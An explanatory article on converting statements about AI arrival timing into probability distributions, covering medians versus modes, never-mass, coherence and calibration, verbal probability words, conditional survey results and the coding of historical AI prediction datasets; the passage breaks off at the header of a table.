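# Turning Statements about AI Timing into a Probability Distribution, and Checking Them for Consistency

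## What a timing claim says and what a probability distribution adds

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Company heads, researchers and forecasters publish such estimates, and governments and people choosing careers plan around them. Most are loose phrases such as "two to three years", "as early as 2026" or "probably within a decade". A probability distribution over arrival dates gives more information, because it assigns a probability to every date and to the possibility that the event never happens. Turning a phrase into a distribution requires deciding what the speaker meant, and there is usually more than one defensible interpretation.

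The "two years" in "I have a two-year AGI timeline" could be a mean, a median or a mode. In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short LessWrong note from April 2026, Koby Lewis describes first taking it for the mean, the average over all the dates the speaker thinks possible. Lewis now guesses that most people intend the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, because forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold use the median when they specify a metric. That is weak evidence about casual talk, since people who define a metric are not typical of people who mention timelines. Lewis also allows that some speakers have no metric in mind. One reader who replied to the note usually thinks of the mode, the single most likely arrival time, and remarked that this tends to make timelines sound shorter. Asking speakers directly doesn't always help. The Dutch environmental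 assessment agency PBL warns in its guidance on questioning experts that people asked for the median sometimes give the mean.

Listeners also interpret a named year as a deadline. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), observes that academics may hope their audience takes the year as a median, but most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

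The gap between these readings depends on the speaker's distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version that Ord's essay discusses, the peak is in 2028, the median is in 2030, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. So in 2026 Kokotajlo could truthfully have reported a two-year timeline (the mode) or a four-year one (the median). Somebody who heard "two years" as a deadline would have thought him nearly certain that such AI would arrive by 2028, but he gave that a probability of 27%.

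### The arrival curve

Some fixed vocabulary makes it easier to keep these readings apart. The *milestone* is the defined event whose date is in question, such as AI that can do every remote job. A *point claim* is a statement that names a date, deadline or range without giving a whole distribution. Write $T$ for the time until the milestone. The *arrival curve* is then

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

the probability that the milestone has arrived by time $t$. Statisticians know it as the cumulative distribution function, and O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, a handbook on drawing probabilities out of experts, treat it as the formal definition of a distribution. It can rise or stay level as time passes. It can never fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035.

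A *quantile* is the date at which the curve reaches a given probability. The 10% quantile is the date at which $F$ reaches 0.1, and the median is the 50% quantile. The mode is the period in which the curve rises most steeply. Any point claim becomes a *constraint* on the curve once its meaning is settled. For example, "at least 50% by 2030" requires the curve to be at 0.5 or higher in 2030 but doesn't otherwise restrict it.

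Surveys can ask for quantiles directly. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of respondents for the years by which they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI at human level. Respondents could give a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick "never". The median answers across all groups were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50% year is 18 years after the 10% year, and the 90% year is 35 years after the 50% year. A distribution that stretches further on the late side than on the early side, as this one does, has *right skew*. Most published AI timelines have right skew, which is why the mode usually comes before the median.

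Giving two quantiles is also clearer than giving a single year, because readers will not mistake either year for a deadline. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarizing one large survey of researchers by saying that the median expert thinks the automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

The *hazard* is the chance of arrival in the next short interval, given no arrival so far. It is calculated from the same distribution but differs from the interval's original probability, as Kokotajlo's numbers show. Ord splits them by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends without the milestone, 72% of the original probability is left, and the next term's share of it is 35/72, or 49%. If that term also ends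 without it, 37% is left, and the following term's share is 13/37, or 35%. Someone who holds this distribution and hasn't seen the milestone by January 2033 should therefore put about 35% on the next four years, provided they have learned nothing else relevant.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* presents a very simple model of the hazard. It treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't, and introduces Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of success. After $N$ years of failure, the rule puts the chance for the next year at $1/(N+2)$. With 70 failed years, that is 1/72, or about 1.4%. This shouldn't be taken as a serious forecast, since the rule ignores everything known about AI except the number of failed years, but it shows how the hazard can fall slightly each year solely because AGI hasn't arrived.

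### Never, and why the mean breaks

The *never-mass* is the probability that the milestone never arrives. Lewis mentions two things that could prevent it from arriving, a catastrophe that strikes first or an indefinite ban on development. The arrival curve levels off at one minus the never-mass, so with a never-mass of 5% it levels off at 0.95.

Even a small probability of "never" makes the ordinary mean unusable. Suppose a speaker gives 95% to arrival in exactly two years and 5% to never. Computing the mean requires a number for "never". If that number is 1,000 years, the mean is $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 1000 = 51.9$ years. If it is a million years, the mean is about 50,000 years. No number is large enough to be correct, and the mean grows without limit as the number does. One can either place the 5% at infinity, which makes the mean infinite, or hold that $T$ has no value when the milestone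 never comes, which makes the mean undefined. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* gives both options and recommends neither. The median is two years in every case.

Quantiles can still be defined when some of the probability is on "never", because they depend only on where the cumulative curve crosses a given height. The *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, run among readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, offered 21 positions from 2026 onwards, the last two being "later" and "never". The median answer for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts was 2035, and finding it did not require assigning a year to "never". (The poll asked only "by what year", so respondents may have given their own modes or medians.) But a speaker who puts more than 50% on "never" has no median, and in general no quantile exists above the curve's ceiling.

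One repair is to average only over the cases in which the milestone does arrive, which gives the *conditional mean*. This hides the never-mass: a speaker with a never-mass of 5% and another with 60% can both have a conditional mean of two years, though the second thinks AGI will probably never come. The conditional mean can also be infinite. Under Laplace's rule with 70 failed years, the chance of still having no AGI after $n$ more years is $71/(71+n)$. This goes to zero, so there is no never-mass, and the median is 71 years. But the mean is the sum of these chances over all future years, and they shrink too slowly for that sum to be finite. The mean is therefore the least useful reading of "two years" for anyone reconstructing a speaker's view, even if it was the first to occur to Lewis.

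### Coherence and calibration

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) defines two separate standards that a set of probabilities can fail to meet. Probabilities are *coherent* if they follow the rules of probability. They are *calibrated* if they match how often events happen. For example, about two thirds of the events to which a person gives a probability of two thirds should occur.

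Their example of a weather forecaster shows that forecasts can be coherent but poorly calibrated. On certain days he gives rain a probability of 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, which is coherent, but it rains on only half of those days. His forecasts still have some value, because a listener who knows his record can treat a stated 2/3 as 1/2.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be incoherent. Suppose 60% of the events a colleague rated at 60% have happened, and half of those she rated at 50%. On Friday she gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday and a 50% chance of rain at some time during the weekend. Her forecasts are incoherent because Saturday is part of the weekend, so the weekend probability can't be lower. Her hit rates need not suffer, because each forecast is pooled with hundreds of unrelated ones. Someone who gives an AI milestone a 50% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by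 2035 makes the same mistake.

For AGI, coherence is much easier to test than calibration, because it can be checked from the speaker's own words alone. Testing calibration requires a long list of settled forecasts, and AGI will arrive once at most. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks experts' lack of a track record on AGI as the most important limitation of expert surveys, even though experts know AI systems well. The best substitute is their record on other questions, but the general findings about people's calibration are discouraging. Anthony O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), cites studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure of, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges held the true value. He adds that the researchers may have picked questions with surprising answers, which would account for some of the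 gap.

A speaker's confidence in his own probabilities doesn't show that they are well calibrated. Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. Even the forecaster in the example above who was wrong about half of his rainy days would have expected a good record.

### Describing a belief and making a forecast

People convert timing claims into probabilities for two purposes. A historian, journalist or policy analyst may want to know what a speaker believes. An investor or minister may want to know when the milestone will come, and treats the speaker as one source of evidence among others. Lindley and colleagues call these the internal and external approaches. In the internal approach, the investigator assumes that the speaker has, in some sense, a coherent set of probabilities, and tries to estimate them by treating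 the speaker's statements as distorted measurements. In the external approach, the investigator starts with their own probabilities and revises them in light of what the speaker said.

The same statement can give different numbers under the two approaches. In one of their worked examples, the investigator starts at 50% and the expert states 67%. The best estimate of what the expert really believes is 66%, after a slight correction for error in putting a belief into figures. The investigator's own probability for the event rises to 75%. This is higher than the expert's figure because the example assumes that the expert's beliefs are less extreme than the evidence behind them warrants. If the expert were assumed to be overconfident instead, the investigator's probability would end up below 67%.

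A weakness of the internal approach is that the speaker may have no finished distribution in mind. O'Hagan and colleagues report from psychological research that people form probability judgments when they are asked for them, and that the context affects the result. One example is the *framing effect*, in which rewording a question without changing its content changes the answer. The effect is strong in surveys on AI timing. A reconstructed arrival curve is therefore best treated as a description that fits what the speaker said, since the speaker may not have had that curve in mind beforehand.

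*Pooling*, which combines several people's distributions into one, is part of forecasting. O'Hagan asks of any pooled result, "Whose probability distribution is this?", and answers that no individual holds a distribution pooled by formula. Such a distribution may still be a good forecast, but it poorly describes what anyone in the group thinks.

### A speaker to practise on

The worked numbers here come from an invented speaker, because real statements raise several difficulties at once. The speaker is asked when AI will be able to do every remote job and answers, "an even chance within three years, 90% within fifteen".

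Taken at face value, that fixes two points on the arrival curve, $F(3) = 0.5$ and $F(15) = 0.9$, with time in years from the date of the statement. The median is three years, but the next 40 points of probability take another twelve, so the distribution is strongly skewed to the right. If three years pass without the milestone, the speaker is committed to a $0.4/0.5 = 80\%$ chance that it arrives in the following twelve. The hazard has to average about 21% a year over the first three years and about 13% a year over the next twelve.

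The two claims don't determine the mode or the chance of arrival in the first year, which could be 5%, for example, or 40%. The last 10% of the probability could be for late arrival, for no arrival at all, or for some of each, so the ordinary mean may not exist. The claims are coherent with each other, but nobody can yet say whether the speaker is calibrated. A journalist who had asked only for "your timeline" would probably have written down "three years".

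Getting from an answer like this to a usable distribution takes six steps, in this order:

1. Pin down the claim: which milestone, under what conditions, and how strongly the speaker committed to it.
2. Convert it into constraints on the arrival curve. Here the speaker has done most of the work by giving probabilities. "Probably within a decade" needs a good deal more.
3. Fit a curve through the points, which means choosing a family of curves, since two points never determine a whole distribution.
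4. Check it against the speaker's other statements, both those from the same occasion and those from other years, where a mode that the press reported as a median can look like a change of mind.
5. Judge its precision, so that a rough remark doesn't end up as a probability with two decimal places.
6. Correct it for likely miscalibration and combine it with other evidence. Only someone making a forecast of their own needs this step. For a description of the speaker's belief it would be a mistake, because it replaces the speaker's view with the investigator's.

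## Pinning down the event, the conditions and the strength of the claim

A timing claim should be recorded before anyone gives it a number. The record should include the exact words, the speaker, the date, the question the speaker was answering, the milestone, any conditions, and the kind of statement. The kind of statement determines whether the claim restricts the arrival curve at all.

A forecast states what the speaker believes will happen. A goal is what the speaker is trying to achieve, and people can sincerely hold goals that they expect to miss. A warning gives a date that listeners should be ready for, which can be reasonable at a probability of 10% if the event is serious enough. A statement of possibility, such as "AGI by 2028 is possible", only rules out a probability of zero. Statements often combine two of these types, particularly when a company head is speaking to investors,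 and the record should then show both readings.

### OpenAI's March 2028 date

OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is easy to misread as a forecast. In late October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, summarized a company livestream in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "set internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

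Journalists reported this goal with varying strength. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) says OpenAI is "aiming to build" the two systems. *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) uses "will have" in the headline and "is tracking toward" in the opening lines. A writer for The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a "very specific prediction" that the company "expects" to have such systems on those dates. Pachocki may have put it more strongly aloud than Altman did in writing, so it's worth recording which of them is being quoted.

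The question that prompted a statement matters too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), when Altman was asked when AGI will happen, he gave the March 2028 goal instead of an AGI date, because he preferred to set a target he could define rather than try to define AGI in a way that would satisfy everyone. Someone who saw only the question and the date would record a forecast of AGI by March 2028, which Altman did not make.

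OpenAI returned to the date twice, first in Altman and Pachocki's essay *Built for broad benefit* (2026) and then in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date of statement | Key words | What should exist by March 2028 | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "internal goals", "may totally fail" | a "true automated AI researcher" | goal |
| June 2026 | "internal belief", "we may have" | AI systems doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff | hedged forecast |
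| September 2026 | "strong progress toward" | an automated AI researcher (the stated aim is one that works under human supervision) | progress report on a goal |

Only the June statement is worded as a belief, and its milestone is weaker. AI systems could be doing a third of the research at OpenAI before anyone would call one of them a true automated researcher. "Strong progress" is compatible with finishing two years late. So the three statements are not forecasts that agree, even though they repeat the same date.

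The milestone is also still loosely defined. Fortune (2026) described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, whereas OpenAI mentioned work under human supervision. A system could do both, but two people betting on March 2028 would want to know beforehand whether a system that only investigates questions people give it would count.

They would also want to know who decides whether a goal has been met. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the earlier goal, the research intern. It defined an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some work that would occupy a skilled researcher for days. The same post reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention. This fits "under human direction",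 but an outside judge might have set a stricter test.

The claim is also conditional, because OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop development if proceeding posed an unacceptable safety risk. It had already paused some training that summer.

The October statement therefore implies very little about the arrival curve. Altman presumably wouldn't have announced a goal he thought hopeless, and he plainly didn't think success was assured. A probability anywhere from 10% to 80% by March 2028 is a defensible reading. A constraint that loose will rarely change a fitted curve, and it is usually better to leave the statement out than to enter it as a median.

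### One milestone per curve

"AGI" has many definitions, and claims that use different ones cannot go on the same curve. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes a definition used on Metaculus for being both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind, so AI might do remote jobs or help with science long before meeting it. But it doesn't require AI to pursue long tasks or have new scientific insights, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. This milestone could therefore come before or after "AI that can do every remote job". Anthropic uses yet another definition for "powerful AI".

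Forecasters can disagree widely about AI timelines even when they consider the same milestone. In a 2023 dialogue that Habryka introduced and summarized in *AI Timelines*, three forecasters estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, therefore overstates the role of definitions by attributing almost all of the variance in public AGI timelines to people confusing different levels of capability, and very little to real disagreement about technical progress. Fixing the milestone is still necessary, because otherwise nobody could tell how much of the gap between forecasts was real disagreement.

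That question is about when AI will be *able* to replace the jobs, which might be years before employers use it to do so. A milestone can also require that the system is on sale, that it costs less than a certain amount, or that some group of people agrees it exists.

### Conditions

Many forecasts apply only if something else holds: "if progress continues", "barring a war", "unless governments step in". Call the condition $C$. The arrival curve is then

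$$F(t) = P(C)\,F(t \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,F(t \mid \text{not } C),$$

where $F(t \mid C)$ is the probability of arrival by time $t$ if the condition holds. A conditional forecast supplies only that one term. To get the whole curve, one also needs the probability of the condition and some view of what happens if it fails.

Suppose the invented speaker had said "an even chance within three years, unless governments ban it", and gave a 90% chance of no ban. If a ban made arrival impossible, $F(3)$ would be $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If a ban made arrival certain, which is absurd, $F(3)$ would be $0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55$. The condition hardly matters here, because it changes $F(3)$ by at most 0.05. If the speaker gave only a 50% chance of no ban, $F(3)$ could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the "even chance" would be a poor guide to it.

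Some surveys ask when an event will happen, assuming that it does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such regular survey, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's April and May 2026 wave. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

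Since the condition is arrival before 2100, nothing can arrive before 2100 if it fails, and the second term in the formula is zero. The rest is multiplication:

- by 2039, $0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\%$
- by 2050, $0.8 \times 0.50 = 40\%$
- by 2065, $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. It is the year when the conditional curve reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, which is about 2057 by linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 points. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 as well as no arrival at all. The superforecasters, people with strong records on other forecasting questions, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability of arrival by 2047 is about 40%. It is easy to leave out the condition, as the Institute's own heading for this result does when it gives 2050 as the median forecast.

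The 40% is only approximate, since multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. For example, suppose three panelists give the condition probabilities of 50%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional probabilities of arrival by 2050 are, in the same order, 50%, 20% and 80%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional probabilities are 25%, 16% and 76%, with a median of 25%. If the conditional probabilities were instead 20%, 80% and 50%, the two medians would be the same, but the unconditional probabilities would be 10%, 64% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. Finding the correct median requires the individual responses, so that each person's two answers can be multiplied before the median is taken.

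The event in the LEAP question also differs from the arrival of AGI. The system must be commercially available. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Most of the panel must then agree that such a system exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but expects most of the panel to take another three years to agree that it exists, should answer 2043. Answers to questions about what a panel will conclude have been misreported before. The Institute revised the report it published with *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had presented answers about how many panelists would choose a scenario as if they were probabilities of the scenario.

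When the condition is something other than arrival, both terms of the formula matter. In the dialogue that Habryka published, Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would judge a certain model of AI progress, based on growth in computing power, to have captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of such models, he would more or less agree with Cotra, whose median was 13 years. If they are wrong, his timelines get much longer. Taken at face value, that puts his probability of arrival within 13 years at no less than $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$. His overall median of 40 years also constrains his forecast for the case where the model is wrong. For example, if he would give an 80% chance of arrival by year 40 with the model right, he must give about 20% with it wrong, since the two have to average 50%. Someone who heard only his 40-year median would probably not guess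 that he gave at least a 25% chance of arrival within 13 years.

### Words for likelihood

When a forecast uses a word instead of a number, readers have to infer the probability, and they can infer very different ones. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, describes a case from 1951 in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An official estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and a State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent had in mind 65/35 in favor of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

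Kent and a colleague tried to fix values for such words. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then dropped the scheme because its distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. The second version had five levels between impossibility and certainty. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. Kent gave "possible" no odds. He wanted analysts to use it, along with "could", "may" and "might", only for events whose chances they couldn't estimate, and never to strengthen it with an adjective such as "serious". He admitted that in ordinary speech people also use "possible" for a low probability, somewhere below 20%, 30% or 40%.

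Kent's chart set out how he thought analysts should write. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, measured what such words meant to the people using them. He sent a questionnaire to American intelligence and policy offices and got replies from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, they gave a percentage or marked the expression as unsuitable for a percentage. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common answer.

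Analysts largely agreed on what "probably" means. Their most common answer was 75%, and 90% of them answered within 10 points of it. "Likely" had a most common answer of 70% with 83% agreement, and "will" had 100% with 91% agreement. "Expect", which is common in statements about AI timing, failed the test because only 64% of analysts answered within 10 points of the most common answer, 80%. Agreement was lower still for "could" (60%) and "possibly" (53%), which both had a most common answer of 50%. Policy officers, who read the reports, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts who write them. For "highly likely", the policy officers' most common answer was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%.

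These results show how much the press changed OpenAI's goal. The analysts most commonly read "will have" by 2028 as a 100% forecast and "expects" as an 80% forecast, but Altman had given no odds.

The 50% for "possibly" is less reliable than the other numbers. Wark recorded one figure per answer, using the midpoint when a respondent marked a range. He notes that Kent's own range for "possible", 10 to 90, would have been recorded as 50. Some of the 50s may therefore have come from people who thought the word could mean almost any probability. Later research supports this. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In another synthesis, covering 20 studies, the answers for "possible" split into two groups, one near zero and one near fifty, so an average describes neither group.

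In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková showed people distributions of some product feature and asked for natural sentences containing "will" or "can". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They typically used "can" for the maximum, often with "up to". In Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova's *Verbal Probabilities*, speakers similarly connected "certain" with low values and "possible" with high or maximal ones, which were unlikely. Yet a further experiment in *Can > Will* showed that listeners take even "can" statements to describe probable outcomes, so they may misunderstand a speaker who means an extreme case.

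"AGI could arrive as early as 2027" probably works the same way, with 2027 at the early edge of what the speaker thinks plausible. This extrapolates from batteries to dates, but "as early as" marks one end of a range of dates, roughly as "up to" does for battery life. Such wording may mislead people more in warnings than in promises. Filkukova and Teigen, in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, asked people how often various effects of cosmetics and drugs occur. People judged side effects that "can" happen to be more frequent than the intended benefits.

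"Fifty-fifty" can be ambiguous even though it contains a number. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some people who answer 50% mean that they have no idea. As a result, surveys that ask for a percentage tend to collect too many 50s. Someone who says "it's fifty-fifty whether we get AGI by 2030" could therefore be giving a median of 2030 or declining to forecast.

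A second date usually shows whether someone who says "fifty-fifty" is giving a probability. A person who says fifty-fifty for AGI by 2030 and again for AGI by 2040 either believes that AGI cannot arrive in the 2030s or isn't giving probabilities. The invented speaker passes this test because they gave "an even chance" within three years and 90% within fifteen.

### Letting a language model do the reading

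Someone coding several hundred quotations may want a language model to assign the numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested whether models understand expressions of probability as people do. They gave eleven expressions to 19 models, ten times each, asked for a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with the averages from the synthesis of 20 human studies.

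The models put the words in the same order as people did, and agreed with them almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers were higher on average than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, most models became more consistent with themselves but agreed less with each other.

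Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5's average error was about 4.5 points. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse. The test is limited because it used one fixed prompt and the human averages are decades old, so some of the gap could come from changes in people's usage.

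Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the words that models use in their own answers. They collected the values people assign to 115 expressions and used them to score the confidence of models' answers to test questions. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. The study also found that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, which agrees with Petridis and colleagues.

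In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked models how sure another speaker was of a statement. Seven of ten models gave human-like numbers overall, but their answers depended much more than people's did on whether the statement was true. Nobody yet knows which claims about AGI dates are true, but a model may have absorbed a view and could therefore read "AGI is likely by 2030" as a higher or lower probability than the speaker meant. It is safer to have the model find and classify the phrases, and then take the probabilities from a fixed table.

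### A table of ranges

The table below combines Kent's chart, Wark's ranges for expressions with a consensus, and the medians of a 2015 survey, which *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces. The ranges in the last column are a judgment based on the other three columns, and are wider where those disagree. All figures are percentages.

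| Phrase | Kent's chart | Wark's range | 2015 median | Range to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 87–99 | 80–100 | 95 | 85–99 |
| highly likely | 87–99 | 75–95 | 90 | 80–95 |
| likely, probably | 63–87 | 60–80 | 70 | 60–85 |
| expect | 63–87 (proposed) | no consensus, most often 80 | – | 55–90 |
| better than even | – | 50–70 | 60 | 50–70 |
| about even, fifty-fifty | 40–60 | – | 50 | 45–55, or nothing if it may mean "don't know" |
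| could, might, possible | no odds | no consensus, most often 50 | – | above 0 |
| unlikely, probably not | 20–40 | 10–30 | 20–25 | 10–35 |
| almost certainly not | 2–12 | – | – | 1–12 |

Under the table's ranges, "AGI will probably arrive by 2035" becomes the constraint $0.60 \le F(2035) \le 0.85$. The table covers only forecasts, so the "almost certain" row does not apply to "We will build it by 2028" if the speaker is expressing determination.

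Negative phrases need their own row, because the probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100%. In the human averages that Petridis and colleagues used, they add up to 85%. If a speaker calls AGI before 2035 unlikely, the range to use is 10–35%, not the 15–40% you would get by subtracting the range for "likely" from 100%.

The ranges describe groups, and individuals often fall outside them. One in five of Wark's analysts gave "unlikely" a value outside 10–30%. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. AGI would be unprecedented, which would tend to lower the reading, and very consequential, which would tend to raise it. The table's numbers are not adjusted for either effect, and they are a fallback for speakers who have given only words. If a speaker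 has ever attached a figure to the same word, that figure is better evidence of their meaning than any survey of other people.

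## Converting dates, deadlines and ranges into points on the curve

A likelihood word such as "probably" gives a probability, and a time expression such as "by 2035" determines where on the arrival curve to place it. "AGI will probably arrive by 2035" and "AGI will probably not arrive before 2035" share the likelihood word and the year, but the first raises the curve around 2035 and the second lowers it. Many claims have no likelihood word, which leaves only the time expression to convert.

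Two groups of researchers converted such expressions from the same collection of predictions and got different dates, largely because they chose different rules.

### Two codings of one collection

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. To compare these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he called a median estimate. He used the year the predictor gave with a 50% probability or, for a range, the midpoint rounded down. He did not adjust dates for partial AI or superintelligent AI, because the collection had about equal numbers of each.

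Some phrases, such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", didn't fit these rules. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong asks, "is that a range or an end-date?" He made a judgment call each time after reading extracts from the source. For a statement made in 2000, "within thirty years" becomes 2015 if it is a range and 2030 if it is an end-date. Armstrong also published a copy of the data without his estimates and encouraged readers to fix their criteria first and then produce their own.

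AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015) replaces the single year with two. The *latest improbable year* is the latest year by which the speaker implied that AI was less likely than not to exist. The *earliest probable year* is the earliest year by which the speaker implied that it was more likely than not. (AI Impacts abbreviates them to maxIY and minPY.) On the arrival curve,

$$F(\text{latest improbable year}) \le 0.5, \qquad F(\text{earliest probable year}) \ge 0.5.$$

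A statement can give a latest improbable year, an earliest probable year, or both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a latest improbable year of 2080 and no earliest probable year. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, so the median is 2045.

AI Impacts also edited the collection, reducing it from 95 entries to 65. It removed summaries of large surveys, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, statements that weren't about general AI, and some data that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. It also added a few predictions it knew of.

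| Coding | Entries | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single year, original list | 95 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's single year, edited list | 65 | 2030 | 2046 |
| Latest improbable year | up to 65 | 2033 | 2067 |
| Earliest probable year | up to 65 | 2037 | 2067 |

Editing the list left the median of Armstrong's years at 2030, so the later medians, 2033 and 2037, come from the new rules. Some statements supply only one of the two years, so the two medians describe partly different people, and the gap between them doesn't measure anybody's uncertainty.

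AI Impacts shows how its rules differ from Armstrong's with the statements "AI will come in about 100 years" and "AI will come within about 100 years". If both were made in 2000, Armstrong's rules give 2100 for the first and, if "within" introduces a range, 2050 for the second. AI Impacts doubts that people who choose different wordings mean dates 50 years apart. Its own rules give both statements an earliest probable year of 2100, but only the first also gets a latest improbable year of 2100. The person who said "within" may therefore have an earlier median, but the coder doesn't guess how much earlier.

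This cautious reading turns another of AI Impacts' examples, "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD", into an earliest probable year of 3000, although the speaker surely thought AI more likely than not long before then. The constraint $F(3000) \ge 0.5$ is correct and harmless, since it rules out almost no plausible curve. But treating 3000 as a median and averaging it with other dates distorts the mean. In a list of 50 dates, changing one from 2040 to 3000 raises the mean by 19 years. AI Impacts attributes its means of 2067 to a few extreme outliers and calls those means "fairly meaningless".

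Coding rules can also create patterns in the results. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years after the statement. People may like to predict AI about 20 years ahead, but some of the cluster could also come from the coding rule. If a coder treats "within forty years" as a range and records the midpoint, that prediction also lands 20 years ahead. Telling the two explanations apart requires the original wording of the predictions.

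A coding mistake produced one of the best-known findings in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) confirmed in a post with the same title that a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant had led to the false conclusion. Grace could find the error because the data were public.

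### A rule for each expression

AI Impacts' approach is the better starting point for an arrival curve because it treats a deadline as a bound rather than a best guess. The table below extends it to seven common expressions, assuming each forecast is made at the end of 2025. $F(2030)$ is the probability of arrival by the end of 2030. The last column applies Armstrong's rules for comparison.

| Expression | Constraint | Armstrong's single year |
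|---|---|---|
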